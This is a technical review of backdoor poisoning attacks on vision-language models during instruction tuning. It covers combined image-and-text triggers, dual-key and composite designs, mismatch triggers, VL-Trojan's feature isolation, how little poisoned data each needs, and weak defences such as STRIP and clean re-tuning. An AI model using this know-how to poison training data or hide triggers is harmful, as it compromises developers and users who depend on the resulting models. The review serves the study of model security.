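# Backdoor poisoning of vision-language models during instruction tuning: combined image and text triggers, and how little poisoned data they need

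## Vision-language models, instruction tuning and backdoors

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user can give it a photograph and ask what it shows. Developers usually build a VLM from existing parts, then fine-tune it on images paired with instructions and good responses, which is called instruction tuning. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns from a few tampered training examples and shows only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The model answers normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

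Backdoor research on images began with classifiers, where a successful attack produces a wrong label. A VLM generates free text and takes both an image and an instruction as input, so an attacker can put the trigger in either one or in both (a combined trigger). How well each option works depends a good deal on the model's architecture and on which parts change during tuning.

### The three parts of a VLM

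A visual encoder turns the image into vectors, or embeddings. It often comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and captions until a picture and its own caption had similar embeddings. A connector then converts the encoder's output into something a language model can use, and the language model writes the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the notation of *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, an image $I$ becomes $v = E_v(I)$, the connector gives $z = P_\phi(v)$, and the probability of a response $y$ to an instruction $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

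$$p(y \mid x, I) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I)$$

The poisoning experiments repeatedly use two open research models from 2023, LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, which differ mainly in the connector. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, whose connector is a single matrix. It maps each visual vector into the space of the language model's word embeddings, so the language model receives the picture as a sequence of extra "words" next to the question. LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network.

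*OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) is a public replication of DeepMind's Flamingo. It has a heavier connector with two parts. A "resampler" condenses the encoder's output into a fixed number of vectors, 64 in the original *Flamingo* (2022). Cross-attention layers, inserted between the language model's layers, then let each text token draw on those vectors.

### What changes during tuning and what stays frozen

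Gao and colleagues trained OpenFlamingo's connector on web data while keeping the visual encoder and language model frozen, meaning that their parameters did not change. They did not instruction-tune the released models on vision-language tasks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did so in *Otter*. They again froze both large components and trained the resampler, the cross-attention layers and the language model's input and output embeddings, about 1.3 billion parameters in all. Apart from the token embeddings, OpenFlamingo's training can fairly be called "connector only".

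Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, keeping the visual encoder frozen throughout. They first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the matrix and the whole language model on 158,000 instruction samples. Two other accounts get this wrong, according to the LLaVA paper itself. Li and colleagues write that LLaVA trains its vision encoder, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the language model as frozen or lightly fine-tuned. *BackdoorVLM* also freezes the encoder and trains the connector and language model, and calls this common practice.

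A frozen encoder can make a backdoor harder to plant because it fixes the embedding of every image, with or without a trigger, before tuning starts. If a small patch in the corner barely changes the embedding, tuning cannot enlarge that difference, and the trainable parts downstream have to rely on it. *BackdoorVLM* gives some idea of the effect with a comparison on LLaVA-1.5. The attack used a small noise patch on 5% of the data to make the model answer as if it were looking at the Mona Lisa. It succeeded on 59.5% of patched test inputs when the encoder was frozen and on 98.4% when every component was trainable. For an easier goal, a fixed refusal sentence, the gap nearly vanished (99.3% with the frozen encoder against 99.9%), so freezing the encoder hinders some backdoors much more than others.

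### One training example, clean and poisoned

Each instruction-tuning example is a triplet of an image, an instruction and a response. For LLaVA, a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the instructions and responses, using human-written captions and object coordinates instead of the images. The left column below shows a LLaVA triplet for a photograph of people packing luggage into a black car in an underground garage, and the right column shows how an attacker could alter it.

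| | Clean sample | Poisoned sample |
|---|---|---|
| Image | People load luggage into a black SUV | The same photograph with an image trigger on it |
| Instruction | What type of vehicle is featured in the image? | The same question with a short text trigger in it |
| Response | The image features a black sport utility vehicle (SUV). | The image depicts a photo of a banana. |

The banana sentence is the target response that Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) used in their attack on OpenFlamingo in *VL-Trojan*; its pairing with the garage photograph is only an illustration. They chose the banana arbitrarily. A harmless, out-of-place word suits an experiment because one can count how often it appears. A real attacker would want something else, and *BackdoorVLM* covers several possibilities, including an advertisement planted at the end of an otherwise correct answer and the removal of safety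 refusals.

Anyone who reads the right-hand column will notice that something is wrong. This is one reason attackers want to use few poisoned samples, since anyone checking the data is then less likely to come across one.

### Why the attacker needs no control of training

Instruction tuning adjusts the trainable parameters $\theta$ so that the responses in the training set become more probable. Suppose the set holds $N$ clean triplets, $D_c$, and $M$ poisoned ones, $D_p$. The developer minimises the average negative log-probability over the whole pile:

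$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N+M} \sum_{(I,x,y) \in D_c \cup D_p} \; \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I)$$

The inner sum includes only the response tokens, which the model predicts from the image and the instruction, including any triggers they contain. The formula is the same for poisoned and clean samples, so an attacker needs to contribute only data, and a developer who follows the standard recipe on the contaminated set will unknowingly train the backdoor into the model.

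If $\rho = M/(N+M)$ is the poisoned share, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ and $\mathcal{L}_p$ are the average losses on the two subsets, the same loss splits into

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_c + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_p$$

With half a percent of poisoned data, the second term can matter despite its weight of only 0.005, because clean samples do not contain the trigger. A model that can tell triggered inputs from clean ones can reduce $\mathcal{L}_p$ with almost no increase in $\mathcal{L}_c$. If it cannot, the two terms favor different answers to nearly identical inputs, and the model learns the clean answers because clean samples far outnumber poisoned ones. Liang and colleagues identify this conflict as the reason conventional image triggers do poorly against a frozen encoder.

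*BackdoorVLM* uses a slightly different form of the loss, $\mathcal{L}_c + \lambda \mathcal{L}_p$, and sets $\lambda = 1$ for an attacker who can only supply data. This value is correct if the two terms are sums over samples. But the paper writes them as averages, so $\lambda = 1$ would give 200 poisoned samples the same total weight as 20,000 clean ones, which ordinary training does not do. An attacker who controls the training can choose any $\lambda$ or change the loss itself.

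### What the attacker can do and what the attacker knows

Studies of these attacks differ in how much of the training the attacker controls. A data-level attacker adds a few poisoned samples to someone else's training set and has no further influence. This is possible because good instruction-tuning triplets are laborious to produce, so developers use outsourced datasets or have a third-party model write the triplets, as Liang and colleagues point out. A training-level attacker fine-tunes the model and then releases the compromised version for others to use.

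*TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a training-level attack. The backdoored model inserts a fixed piece of text into its description of a triggered image, and a purpose-built loss term keeps the rest of the description faithful to the picture. Lyu's 2025 dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, covers this attack and its successor, VLOOD, and stresses that both work without access to the original training data. A data-level attacker does have access to that data, so a training-level attacker of this kind can't do quite everything a data-level attacker can. Success rates from the two settings measure different things, so ranking them in one list makes little sense.

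Liang and colleagues consider two settings that differ in what the attacker knows about the victim model. In the less strict one, the attacker has the architecture and parameters of the visual encoder but no access to the connector or language model. This assumes very little for open models, since every released OpenFlamingo model and the original LLaVA use the same publicly available CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, but it assumes a lot for a proprietary model with an undisclosed encoder. In the stricter, black-box setting, the attacker knows nothing about the victim's architecture or parameters, and has to design the trigger on a surrogate encoder and hope the effect carries over.

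All this matters only for triggers that the attacker optimises against an encoder. A fixed patch requires no knowledge of the victim at all.

### The older image triggers

Researchers usually compare new attacks with earlier ones developed for image classifiers. BadNets pastes a small patch onto the image. Blended lays a second picture over the whole image at low opacity. SIG adds a faint, regular wave pattern across the image. ISSBA uses a method from steganography to hide a different, nearly invisible pattern in each image. Liang and colleagues also test FTrojan, which alters the image in the frequency domain.

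None of the five takes the victim's visual encoder into account. This was less of a handicap in a classifier trained end to end, where the network could learn to detect the pattern. It makes the five somewhat easy to beat with a trigger fitted to a frozen encoder, so a large margin over them may partly reflect that advantage.

### Measures of success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs for which the model produces the target response. The criterion for success varies. Liang and colleagues count any output that contains the target word. *BackdoorVLM* uses a different test for each goal. A planted refusal must match word for word, a planted advertisement must come at the very end of the answer, and a swapped concept must replace the correct one, as when "banana" appears where the answer should have had "car". The difference between an ASR of 99% for a fixed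 sentence and 70% for a swapped concept may therefore reflect the difficulty of the goals more than the quality of the triggers.

ASR also has to be compared with the rate at which the target response appears without any trigger. In the benchmark's test of safety refusals, the unpoisoned LLaVA-1.5 gave a response that counted as a success on 35.6% of untriggered inputs. In the car-to-banana test, a BadNets patch at a poisoning rate of about 1% reached an ASR of 17.1% on the same model. But the poisoned model also output "banana" on 11.2% of inputs with no patch, so most of that apparent success was not due to the trigger.

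A backdoor that ruins the model would be easy to notice, so researchers also measure clean performance, which is performance on inputs without a trigger. For captions, the standard measure is CIDEr, which scores the overlap between a generated caption and several human ones and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. CIDEr is not a percentage, and values above 100 are common. For questions about images, researchers use the VQA score, which measures how often the model's answers agree with a set of human answers.

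*BackdoorVLM* reports that fine-tuning on poisoned data raised the CIDEr score of LLaVA-1.5 from 106.1 to around 126, and that of Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model from Alibaba, from 37.6 to between 136 and 139. It also warns that the score varies widely with response format. The scores rose because the models learned the style of the test captions from similar captions in the fine-tuning set, not because they understood images better. The VQA scores fell slightly, from 76.7 to about 75.2 on LLaVA-1.5, but the comparison is with the model before any fine-tuning, so either the poison or the fine-tuning could have caused the drop. Liang and colleagues used a better control, a model tuned on the same data without poison. It scored 87.17 on the COCO caption set, and the backdoored model scored 87.19.

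### Poisoning rate and poison count

The poisoning rate, $\rho$ in the loss above, is the share of training samples that are poisoned, and the poison count, $M$, is the number of poisoned samples. *BackdoorVLM* instead divides by the number of clean samples, so adding 1,000 poisoned samples to 20,000 clean ones gives a rate of 5% rather than 4.8%. The difference is negligible at the low rates that matter most here.

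Whether poisoned data is measured as a rate or a count matters because tuning sets differ so much in size. Liang and colleagues put 116 poisoned samples into each of two datasets. These samples made up 0.5% of LADD, a set of image descriptions, and 0.16% of a set of spot-the-difference tasks. The percentages imply that the first set had about 23,000 samples and the second 72,500. Their lowest rate on LADD, 0.1%, amounted to 23 poisoned samples.

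Both datasets are small parts of MIMIC-IT, a collection of 2.4 million instances according to the survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023). The table applies the same arithmetic to MIMIC-IT and to tuning sets whose sizes the two LLaVA papers report.

| Tuning set | Samples | Poison count at 0.1% | Poisoning rate of 23 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LADD | about 23,000 | 23 | 0.1% |
| LLaVA | 158,000 | 158 | 0.015% |
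| LLaVA-1.5 | 665,000 | 665 | 0.0035% |
| IDEFICS | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.0023% |
| MIMIC-IT, complete | 2.4 million | 2,400 | 0.001% |
| Qwen-VL | 50 million | 50,000 | 0.00005% |

Researchers disagree about whether the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs is closer to a fixed fraction of the dataset or a fixed number of samples. An attacker who needs 0.1% of the data must place 23 samples in a dataset of LADD's size and 1,000 in a dataset of one million, whereas a fixed requirement of 23 samples would be the same for both. An experiment on a single dataset of 23,000 samples cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

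## Triggers that need both an image and a text part

Counting poisoned samples is more complicated when a trigger has both an image part and a text part, because the attacker may also need samples that carry only one of them. Whether these samples are necessary depends on how the two parts should work together, since some backdoors activate only when both are present and others when either one is. One 2025 design uses a contradiction between picture and question as its trigger instead of a fixed patch or word. For example, the question may be about a red bus while the photograph shows a white one.

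| Image part | Text part | Both parts required | Either part sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | normal response | normal response |
| present | absent | normal response | target response |
| absent | present | normal response | target response |
| present | present | target response | target response |

The third column of the table is logical AND, and the fourth is logical OR. If an attacker contributes only samples that contain both parts, those samples and the clean data determine the top and bottom rows but not the middle two. Four rules then fit the training set equally well: AND, OR, "go by the image part" and "go by the text part". Models often learn something close to the text rule, as *BackdoorVLM* found for VL-Trojan's trigger among others. An attacker who wants AND therefore has to add negative samples, which contain one part of the trigger and keep the normal response.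 An attacker who wants OR can instead pair each part on its own with the target response.

The contradiction trigger does not fit into the table because neither input contains a part that could be present or absent. If a bus can only be red or white, the model gives the target response when the colour in the question differs from the colour in the picture, and the normal response when they match. This is an exclusive or (XOR), so neither the question nor the picture alone gives any information about the right response. A model cannot learn the trigger from the text alone, provided the training set also contains matching pairs.

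### The dual-key backdoor

The idea of requiring both parts comes from *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021). The models it attacked answered short questions about pictures and had 23 to 210 million parameters, far fewer than today's VLMs. An object detector picked out 36 regions of the picture and passed only its description of them to the question-answering model. The attack is training-level, except that the attacker cannot change the detector, which comes from a trusted source. The detector therefore restricts the attacker much as a frozen visual encoder would.

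The text part was a fairly unusual opening word, and the image part was a small square patch in the centre of the picture. When both were present, the model was supposed to answer "wallet" to any question.

To get the patch past the detector, Walmer and colleagues designed it to look like a particular object to the detector. They first chose an object and an attribute that the detector knew well but seldom reported, such as flowers and purple. They then pasted the patch onto training pictures, ran the detector, and adjusted the patch's pixels until the detector reported purple flowers. If $p$ is the patch, and $y^i_{\text{obj}}$ and $y^i_{\text{attr}}$ are the detector's predictions for region $i$ of the patched picture, the procedure solves

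$$\min_p \sum_{i=1}^{N_B} \Big[ \mathrm{CE}(y^i_{\text{obj}}, t_{\text{obj}}) + \lambda\, \mathrm{CE}(y^i_{\text{attr}}, t_{\text{attr}}) \Big]$$

Here $t_{\text{obj}}$ and $t_{\text{attr}}$ are the chosen object and attribute, $N_B$ is the number of regions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attribute. CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the detector gives the chosen label a high probability. The detector itself does not change. Cut-outs from photographs of the same kinds of object performed poorly, often worse than a square of plain colour, so they cannot replace the optimisation.

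In the main runs, Walmer and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data and split the poisoned samples into three equal groups. One group had both parts of the trigger and the answer "wallet". The other two were negative groups, which had only the word or only the patch and kept the correct answer. They also trained models without the negative groups. The table gives the share of test inputs that activated the backdoor, averaged over eight training runs.

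| Patch | Negative samples | Both parts | Text part alone | Image part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colour | yes | 78.5% | 22.7% | 0.05% |
| Plain colour | no | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Optimised | yes | 98.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Optimised | no | 99.99% | 98.2% | 0.02% |

Without negative samples, the ASR is nearly perfect, but the patch contributes almost nothing, even when the detector clearly picks it up. The comparison is slightly uneven because the runs without negatives used the whole 1% for samples with both parts, three times as many as in the main runs. This difference could explain a higher ASR, but it can hardly explain why the word alone became enough to trigger the backdoor.

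The patch-only negatives are probably necessary, even though the patch almost never activated the backdoor by itself. Without them, in a training set that contains word-only negatives, the patch alone would predict the answer "wallet", and a model could learn to rely on the patch instead of the word. The experiment didn't test this because it removed both groups of negatives together.

The VQAv2 training set has 443,757 questions, so a 1% poisoning rate is about 4,440 samples, of which 1,480 carry both parts of the trigger. At 0.1%, with about 148 samples carrying both parts and 296 negatives, the optimised patch still reached an ASR of 91.1%, and the word alone activated the backdoor 1.3% of the time. With the plain patch, the ASR fell to 66.7% and the word alone activated the backdoor 45.1% of the time. An attacker therefore needs much less poisoned data when the detector can recognise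 the patch.

The 98.3% is for the best of five optimised patches, on a light model. Across ten model types and four detectors, optimised patches averaged 91.8% and plain ones 77.2%. Larger models used the image part of the trigger somewhat better. With the simplest detector and optimised patches, the largest and smallest models had about the same ASR (88.6% and 88.0%), but the word alone activated the backdoor less often in the largest model (7.2% against 12.2%).

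### Why two keys are harder to stumble on

Walmer and colleagues see stealth as the main advantage of a second key. A user might happen to type the trigger word or photograph something that resembles the patch, but is unlikely to do both at once. The size of this advantage depends on the negative samples. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one question in 1,000 begins with the trigger word and one picture in 1,000 contains something close enough to the patch. A backdoor triggered by the word alone would activate by accident once in 1,000 uses. If the two coincidences are independent, a dual-key backdoor that never responds to one key alone would activate by accident once in a million uses.

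The real models fall short of that. With the optimised patch, the word alone triggers the backdoor 1.1% of the time, which adds about 11 accidental activations per million uses to the one expected from both parts appearing by coincidence. With the plain patch, the figure is about 227 per million, only four times lower than if the trigger had no image part. The rate for the text part alone therefore matters as much as the ASR when judging such an attack.

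A second key helps an attacker less when a defender inspects the model itself. Walmer and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their final-layer weights. The best classifiers scored 0.60 on models with an optimised dual-key trigger and 0.61 on models with a word trigger, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both types of backdoor were about equally hard to detect this way.

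### Composite backdoors and the cost of negative samples

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, extended the idea to prompts with any number of components, each holding one part of the trigger. Positive samples contain all $n$ parts and the target response. Negative samples contain some but not all of the parts and keep the normal response. There are $2^n - 2$ kinds of negative sample, which means two for an image and a question, six for three components and 14 for four.

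The stated poisoning rate, $\eta$, covers only the positive samples. If each kind of negative is $\alpha$ times as numerous as the positives, the attacker has to manipulate a quantity of data equal to

$$\eta\,\big[1 + \alpha(2^n - 2)\big]$$

as a share of the original training set. Huang and colleagues normally set $\alpha = 1$, so with two components the real amount is three times the stated rate.

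It can be higher still when both parts are words. In a text-only test, Huang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, to classify emotions. Without negatives and at a poisoning rate of 10%, one of the two trigger words activated the backdoor on its own almost every time, and the other did so on under 2% of inputs. Weak image signals can't be the cause, because the test had no images. A model trained on two cues that always appear together may learn to rely on only one. Adding negatives with a single trigger word cut the stronger word's activation rate to 2.6%. But the backdoor still activated on 44% of inputs when both words were in the instruction, where only one of them belonged. The researchers then added three more kinds of negatives, so their main result for this task, an ASR of 100% at a poisoning rate of 3%, required another 15% in negative samples. An image patch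 cannot end up inside a question, so a combined image and text trigger needs only the two basic kinds of negatives.

For the multimodal tests, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-13B, both adapted to accept images, on 80,000 samples from LLaVA's instruction data or from VQAv2. The trigger combined a plain patch in the image with an ordinary word placed anywhere in the question. It was meant to make the model give a fixed one-word answer on VQAv2 and add a malicious link to the end of its response on the LLaVA data.

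At $\eta = 10\%$, the ASR exceeded 92% for both models on both datasets, either part alone activated the backdoor on fewer than 10% of inputs, and performance on clean inputs dropped by less than 1.2%. This took 8,000 positive and 16,000 negative samples. Results with less data were more mixed. For LLaMA-7B on VQAv2, the ASR was 89.0% at $\eta = 1\%$, but the word alone activated the backdoor on 21.9% of inputs. At $\eta = 5\%$, the ASR was 95.7% and the word alone worked on 6.0% of inputs. The patch alone almost never activated the backdoor in any run, while the word alone sometimes activated it on more than 60% of inputs.

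In a text-only test with another language model, GPT-J, one trigger word alone activated the backdoor on 35.1% of inputs when there were half as many negatives of each kind as positives. Adding more negatives reduced this rate but also slightly lowered ASR, and the benefit levelled off at around one negative of each kind per positive. Huang and colleagues found a stronger version of the same pattern for LLaMA2-13B on the LLaVA data.

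They assume a training-level attacker. *BackdoorVLM* nevertheless classes composite backdoors as a data-level attack, which is reasonable because the negative samples are just data. Adding both negative and positive samples to someone else's training set would be much more conspicuous than adding only the positive ones, although the negative samples have correct responses.

Huang and colleagues also claim that spreading the parts of a trigger across components makes it stealthier. In their text tests, a language model scored a component's text as less improbable when it contained one trigger word than when it contained two. Most of this advantage disappeared when they measured the entire prompt at once. The advantage matters only if the defender checks each component separately, which is fairly likely when one component is an image and the other is text.

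Huang and colleagues tried one detection method, STRIP, on the multimodal attack. STRIP comes from image classification. It overlays other pictures on a suspicious one and checks whether the answer stays the same, assuming that a trigger survives the overlay and ordinary content does not. It caught fewer than 30% of triggered inputs at a setting that falsely flagged 10% of clean ones. They suspect that answers to clean inputs also stay the same because these answers depend so heavily on the question.

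### Negative samples in instruction-tuned models

The two models in *BackdoorVLM* are closer to current VLMs. Its supplementary experiments used 20,000 clean samples, about 200 positives, and two negatives for every positive, one with only the image part of the trigger and one with only the text part. For the Mona Lisa goal, the text part alone was nearly as effective as the full trigger without negatives in three attacks: a plain noise patch with a word, a version of the dual-key trigger refitted to CLIP, and VL-Trojan.

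Negatives corrected this problem well on Qwen2.5-VL. The text part alone now worked on 8.8% of inputs for the plain patch, 3.1% for the dual-key trigger and 0.2% for VL-Trojan, while the full triggers still worked on 84.7%, 95.7% and 92.7%. Negatives largely failed for the plain patch on LLaVA-1.5, where the text part alone worked on 45.9% of inputs and the full trigger on 49.6%. The dual-key trigger did little better, at 43.4% and 55.5%. VL-Trojan's optimised patch did best, at 26.8% and 77.8%.

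If LLaVA-1.5 cannot detect the plain patch, it cannot distinguish the positives from the word-only negatives, which call for opposite responses equally often. This would explain why the success rate was around one half both with and without the patch. For the other four goals, the rates ranged from 20% to 82%, but the full trigger's rate was always less than five percentage points above the text part's. Negative samples can make a model use the image part only if the encoder's output carries a usable signal of it. Otherwise, they mostly teach the model to respond less often to the text part, which lowers the ASR.

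This is also why a poisoning rate of 1% means such different things for combined triggers.

| Experiment | Stated rate | Positive samples | Negative samples | All manipulated samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-key, VQAv2 | 0.1% | 148 | 296 | 444 |
| Dual-key, VQAv2 | 1% | 1,480 | 2,960 | 4,440 |
| Composite, LLaVA data or VQAv2 | 1% | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Composite, LLaVA data or VQAv2 | 10% | 8,000 | 16,000 | 24,000 |
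| Benchmark, with negatives | 1% | 200 | 400 | 600 |

Only the dual-key rates include the negatives. Counted in the same way, the composite attack at 1% would have a rate of roughly 3%.

### BadSem: a mismatch as the trigger

The BadSem attack uses a mismatch between image and text as its trigger, with no planted patch or word. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce a fixed, unrelated word whenever the question names a colour or an object that contradicts the picture. The attacker changes only the training data and needs no access to the model's internals.

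They built the poisoned samples from ordinary pairs whose questions mention a colour or a common animal, vehicle or food. They made four variants by mismatching either the colour or the object and editing either the question or the picture. They edited questions by replacing one word, and pictures by recolouring the object or using an image-editing model to replace it with another. Three existing VLMs then checked each result, and a sample counted as mismatched if at least two answered that the named thing was absent.

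The attack was tested on LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL with 2 and 7 billion, and Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion. Each model was trained on 5,000 clean samples from either VQAv2 or GQA, another set of questions about pictures. Zhong and colleagues calculate the poisoning rate as a percentage of the clean samples, so 1% means 50 poisoned samples and 5% means 250. The table shows the range of ASRs across the four models at 5%.

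| Variant | VQAv2 | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, edited question | 100% | 99.7–100% |
| Colour, edited picture | 97.1–98.6% | 92.3–95.0% |
| Object, edited question | 99.6–99.9% | 99.2–99.9% |
| Object, edited picture | 95.9–98.4% | 91.0–95.0% |

At the same poisoning rate, a small white square in the corner of the image never achieved an attack success rate above 3%. A visual encoder may discard a small square, but it has to represent colours and objects to be useful, so it already encodes the information BadSem depends on.

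With 50 poisoned samples and no negatives, the object variant with edited questions reached 96.0% on VQAv2 and 91.4% on GQA for Llama 3.2 Vision, and 94.9% and 88.9% for the larger Qwen2-VL. On matching pairs, the backdoor activated in at most 0.12% of cases. However, the result is weaker than it looks.

Zhong and colleagues try several mismatches on each test pair, for example a dog, a cow and a horse in place of a cat, and count a success if any of them produces the target word. If five attempts were independent and each worked 45% of the time, the success rate counted this way would be about 95%. Zhong and colleagues also calculate success per attempt, which rises with the share of poisoned data, but their headline figures use the higher, any-success rate. Most other ASRs in this field come from a single attempt per input, so they are not directly comparable with these figures.

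The other is an odd result from a test of dataset size on the larger Qwen2-VL. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the edited-question object variant had an ASR of 47.2% with 1,000 clean samples, 35.9% with 3,000 and 99.9% with 5,000. The run with 1,000 clean samples included 50 poisoned ones, the same number that had given an ASR of 94.9% alongside 5,000 clean samples. Zhong and colleagues describe a general rise in ASR with data size and do not explain the exception. The other three variants had ASRs of 82% to 99% even with 1,000 clean samples. Fifty poisoned samples were therefore enough in some runs, but until someone repeats the runs, it is unclear whether that number works reliably.

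### What the models learn from a mismatch

A model trained on edited pictures might learn to recognise traces of the editing instead of the mismatch. To test this, Zhong and colleagues gave such models untouched pictures with edited questions. For object mismatches, the backdoor still activated on 93% to 99.6% of pairs, which largely rules out editing traces as the explanation. For colour mismatches on GQA, the rate ranged from 40% to 96% depending on the model, so traces may well play a role there.

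However, the models did not learn a general rule about contradictions. Object mismatches rarely activated a backdoor trained on colour mismatches, and vice versa, with success rates between 1% and 21%. BadSem can therefore be thought of as a family of narrower triggers, each tied to one kind of property.

Clean samples can also help the attacker. Zhong and colleagues added ordinary pairs whose questions mention colours or objects that are in the picture. These pairs serve as negative samples because they contain the same words as the poisoned questions but keep the normal response. They need no manipulation, so a data inspector would find nothing wrong with them. An ordinary question set already includes some, which helps explain why the attack works without extra ones.

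The extra matching pairs matter most for colour. At a 2% poisoning rate, LLaVA-1.5 trained on recoloured VQAv2 pictures gave the target word for 6.8% of matching colour questions, and its accuracy on such questions fell from 62.2% to 57.8%. In a separate test at a 3% poisoning rate, adding the pairs cut LLaVA's false activations from over 4% to under 0.5%. One pair for every two poisoned samples was generally enough. The attack success rate fell by no more than five percentage points for the edited-picture variant and stayed near 100% for the edited-question variant.

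Zhong and colleagues tried two simple defences on models poisoned at 5%. The first was a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, telling the model not to answer misleading or unsafe questions. It did not usefully reduce the ASR, which often rose slightly. The second was further tuning on 500 clean samples, which left most ASRs above 95%. The largest drop, on LLaVA-1.5 with GQA, was from 91.0% to 81.0%. The defence table assigns that row to edited object questions, but its starting values match the main results for edited object pictures, so the labels appear to be misplaced. Both defences are weak, so BadSem's resistance to them is little evidence of how it would fare against a method designed to detect mismatches.

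### What each trigger demands at the moment of use

A backdoor that requires both parts is useful mainly to someone who controls both inputs. Walmer and colleagues imagine automated agents that use a question-answering model to buy and sell used cars. A fraudulent seller could add the patch to the uploaded photographs, but would still need the agent to include the trigger word in its question. The patch's position matters less, since Walmer and colleagues found that their optimised patch worked about as well in random positions as in the centre. If the model has learned only the text part, the attacker doesn't need the patch, and an unsuspecting user can activate the backdoor by using the trigger word.

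If either part alone can trigger the backdoor, an attacker needs to control only one input. They could put the image part on a poster or a web page where the model might process it, and it would work whatever the user asked. With the invented odds above, this backdoor would activate by accident about twice in 1,000 uses, compared with once in a million for a perfect dual-key backdoor.

BadSem doesn't need anything foreign in the image or the text, but the attacker has to know one of them to make the other contradict it. An attacker who can see the image only needs to ask about a colour or object that isn't in it. One who controls a robot's camera could shift the colours with a filter, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, but would then have to wait for a question that mentions a colour, because a question such as "What is happening here?" contains nothing to contradict.

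Ordinary users also ask questions that don't match the picture. Zhong and colleagues list children who call every tablet an iPad, colour-blind users and blurry photographs as ways the trigger might occur in practice. They present these as opportunities for the attack, but someone could also notice the bizarre answer and report it. They measured false-activation rates only on questions that match the picture, so the rates do not capture this risk.

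## How VL-Trojan separates poisoned images from clean ones

BadSem gets around the frozen visual encoder by using colours and objects, which the encoder already represents well. VL-Trojan keeps the patch but redesigns it so that the embeddings of poisoned images lie far from those of clean images and close to each other, which is called feature isolation. Liang and colleagues brought this approach to instruction tuning in a February 2024 preprint.

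Liang and colleagues published a journal version in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in July 2025. Its abstract keeps the search for a text trigger but replaces the preprint's "isolating and clustering strategy" with "active reshaping of poisoned features", which could be a new name for the same method or a revised one. The claimed margin over older attacks fell from 62.52 to 15.68 percentage points. The preprint's margin is the gap in ASR on COCO between VL-Trojan (99.82%) and a BadNets patch (37.30%). With a margin of 15.68 points, the older attack's ASR could be as high as 84%, since no ASR can exceed 100%. The journal version therefore probably compares VL-Trojan with a stronger attack, tests it under harder conditions, or both. The losses and results that follow come from the preprint.

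### Two answers to almost the same input

Suppose an attacker pastes a small patch onto a photograph of a car and replaces the response with the banana sentence. With the encoder frozen, the embedding of the patched photograph, $\hat v$, stays close to the embedding of the original, $v$, throughout tuning.

The resampler and the cross-attention layers then have to make "banana" more probable for $\hat v$ and "car" more probable for clean photographs with nearly the same embedding, so any change that improves the prediction for one kind of sample worsens it for the other.

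Liang and colleagues plot the embeddings of patched and clean images. The two sets largely overlap when the encoder is frozen but form separate groups when it is trainable, because training can enlarge an initially small difference.

The usual measure of closeness here is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both vectors have length 1, it also gives the distance between them:

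$$\|\hat v - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(\hat v, v)$$

A simplified model in which the connector is a linear detector shows why this distance matters. The detector multiplies the embedding by a weight vector $w$ and adds the result to the log-odds of "banana". Raising the probability of "banana" from 2% to 98% takes a change of about eight in the log-odds. If the patched and clean embeddings have a similarity of 0.98, they are only 0.2 apart, and $w$ needs a length of at least 40. At a similarity of 0.19, they are 1.27 apart, and a length of about 6 is enough.

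Long weight vectors also magnify small differences between ordinary photographs, so some clean pictures would produce "banana" too. Training on the clean samples would then shrink the weights. The real connector isn't linear, but much the same trade-off applies.

### The pattern in poisoned CLIP models

The similarity of 0.19 in that example comes from *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023), a study of CLIP models with backdoors. The researchers trained the models from scratch on about three million picture-caption pairs. They had put a trigger on 1,500 of the pictures (0.05%) and replaced their captions with captions about a banana.

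The poisoned pictures showed different subjects but had nearly the same captions. CLIP's training matches pictures to captions, so it pushed the encoder to give these pictures similar embeddings. The trigger was the only visual feature they shared, and the encoder learned to rely on it. With the trigger present, the model classified about 99% of test pictures as bananas.

Bansal and colleagues then embedded 500 ordinary photographs with and without a Blended trigger. The triggered copies formed a separate cluster, far from the originals. The average distance between a photograph and its triggered copy, calculated as $2 - 2\cos$, was 1.62 in the poisoned model (a cosine similarity of about 0.19) and 0.4 in a model trained on clean data (about 0.80). Further training that weakened the backdoor also reduced the poisoned model's distance to 0.57.

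Liang and colleagues took the idea for their trigger from this cluster. In a poisoned CLIP model, training separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. VL-Trojan's attacker cannot rely on this because the victim's encoder is frozen, so the attacker adjusts the trigger until a clean encoder separates the images in the same way.

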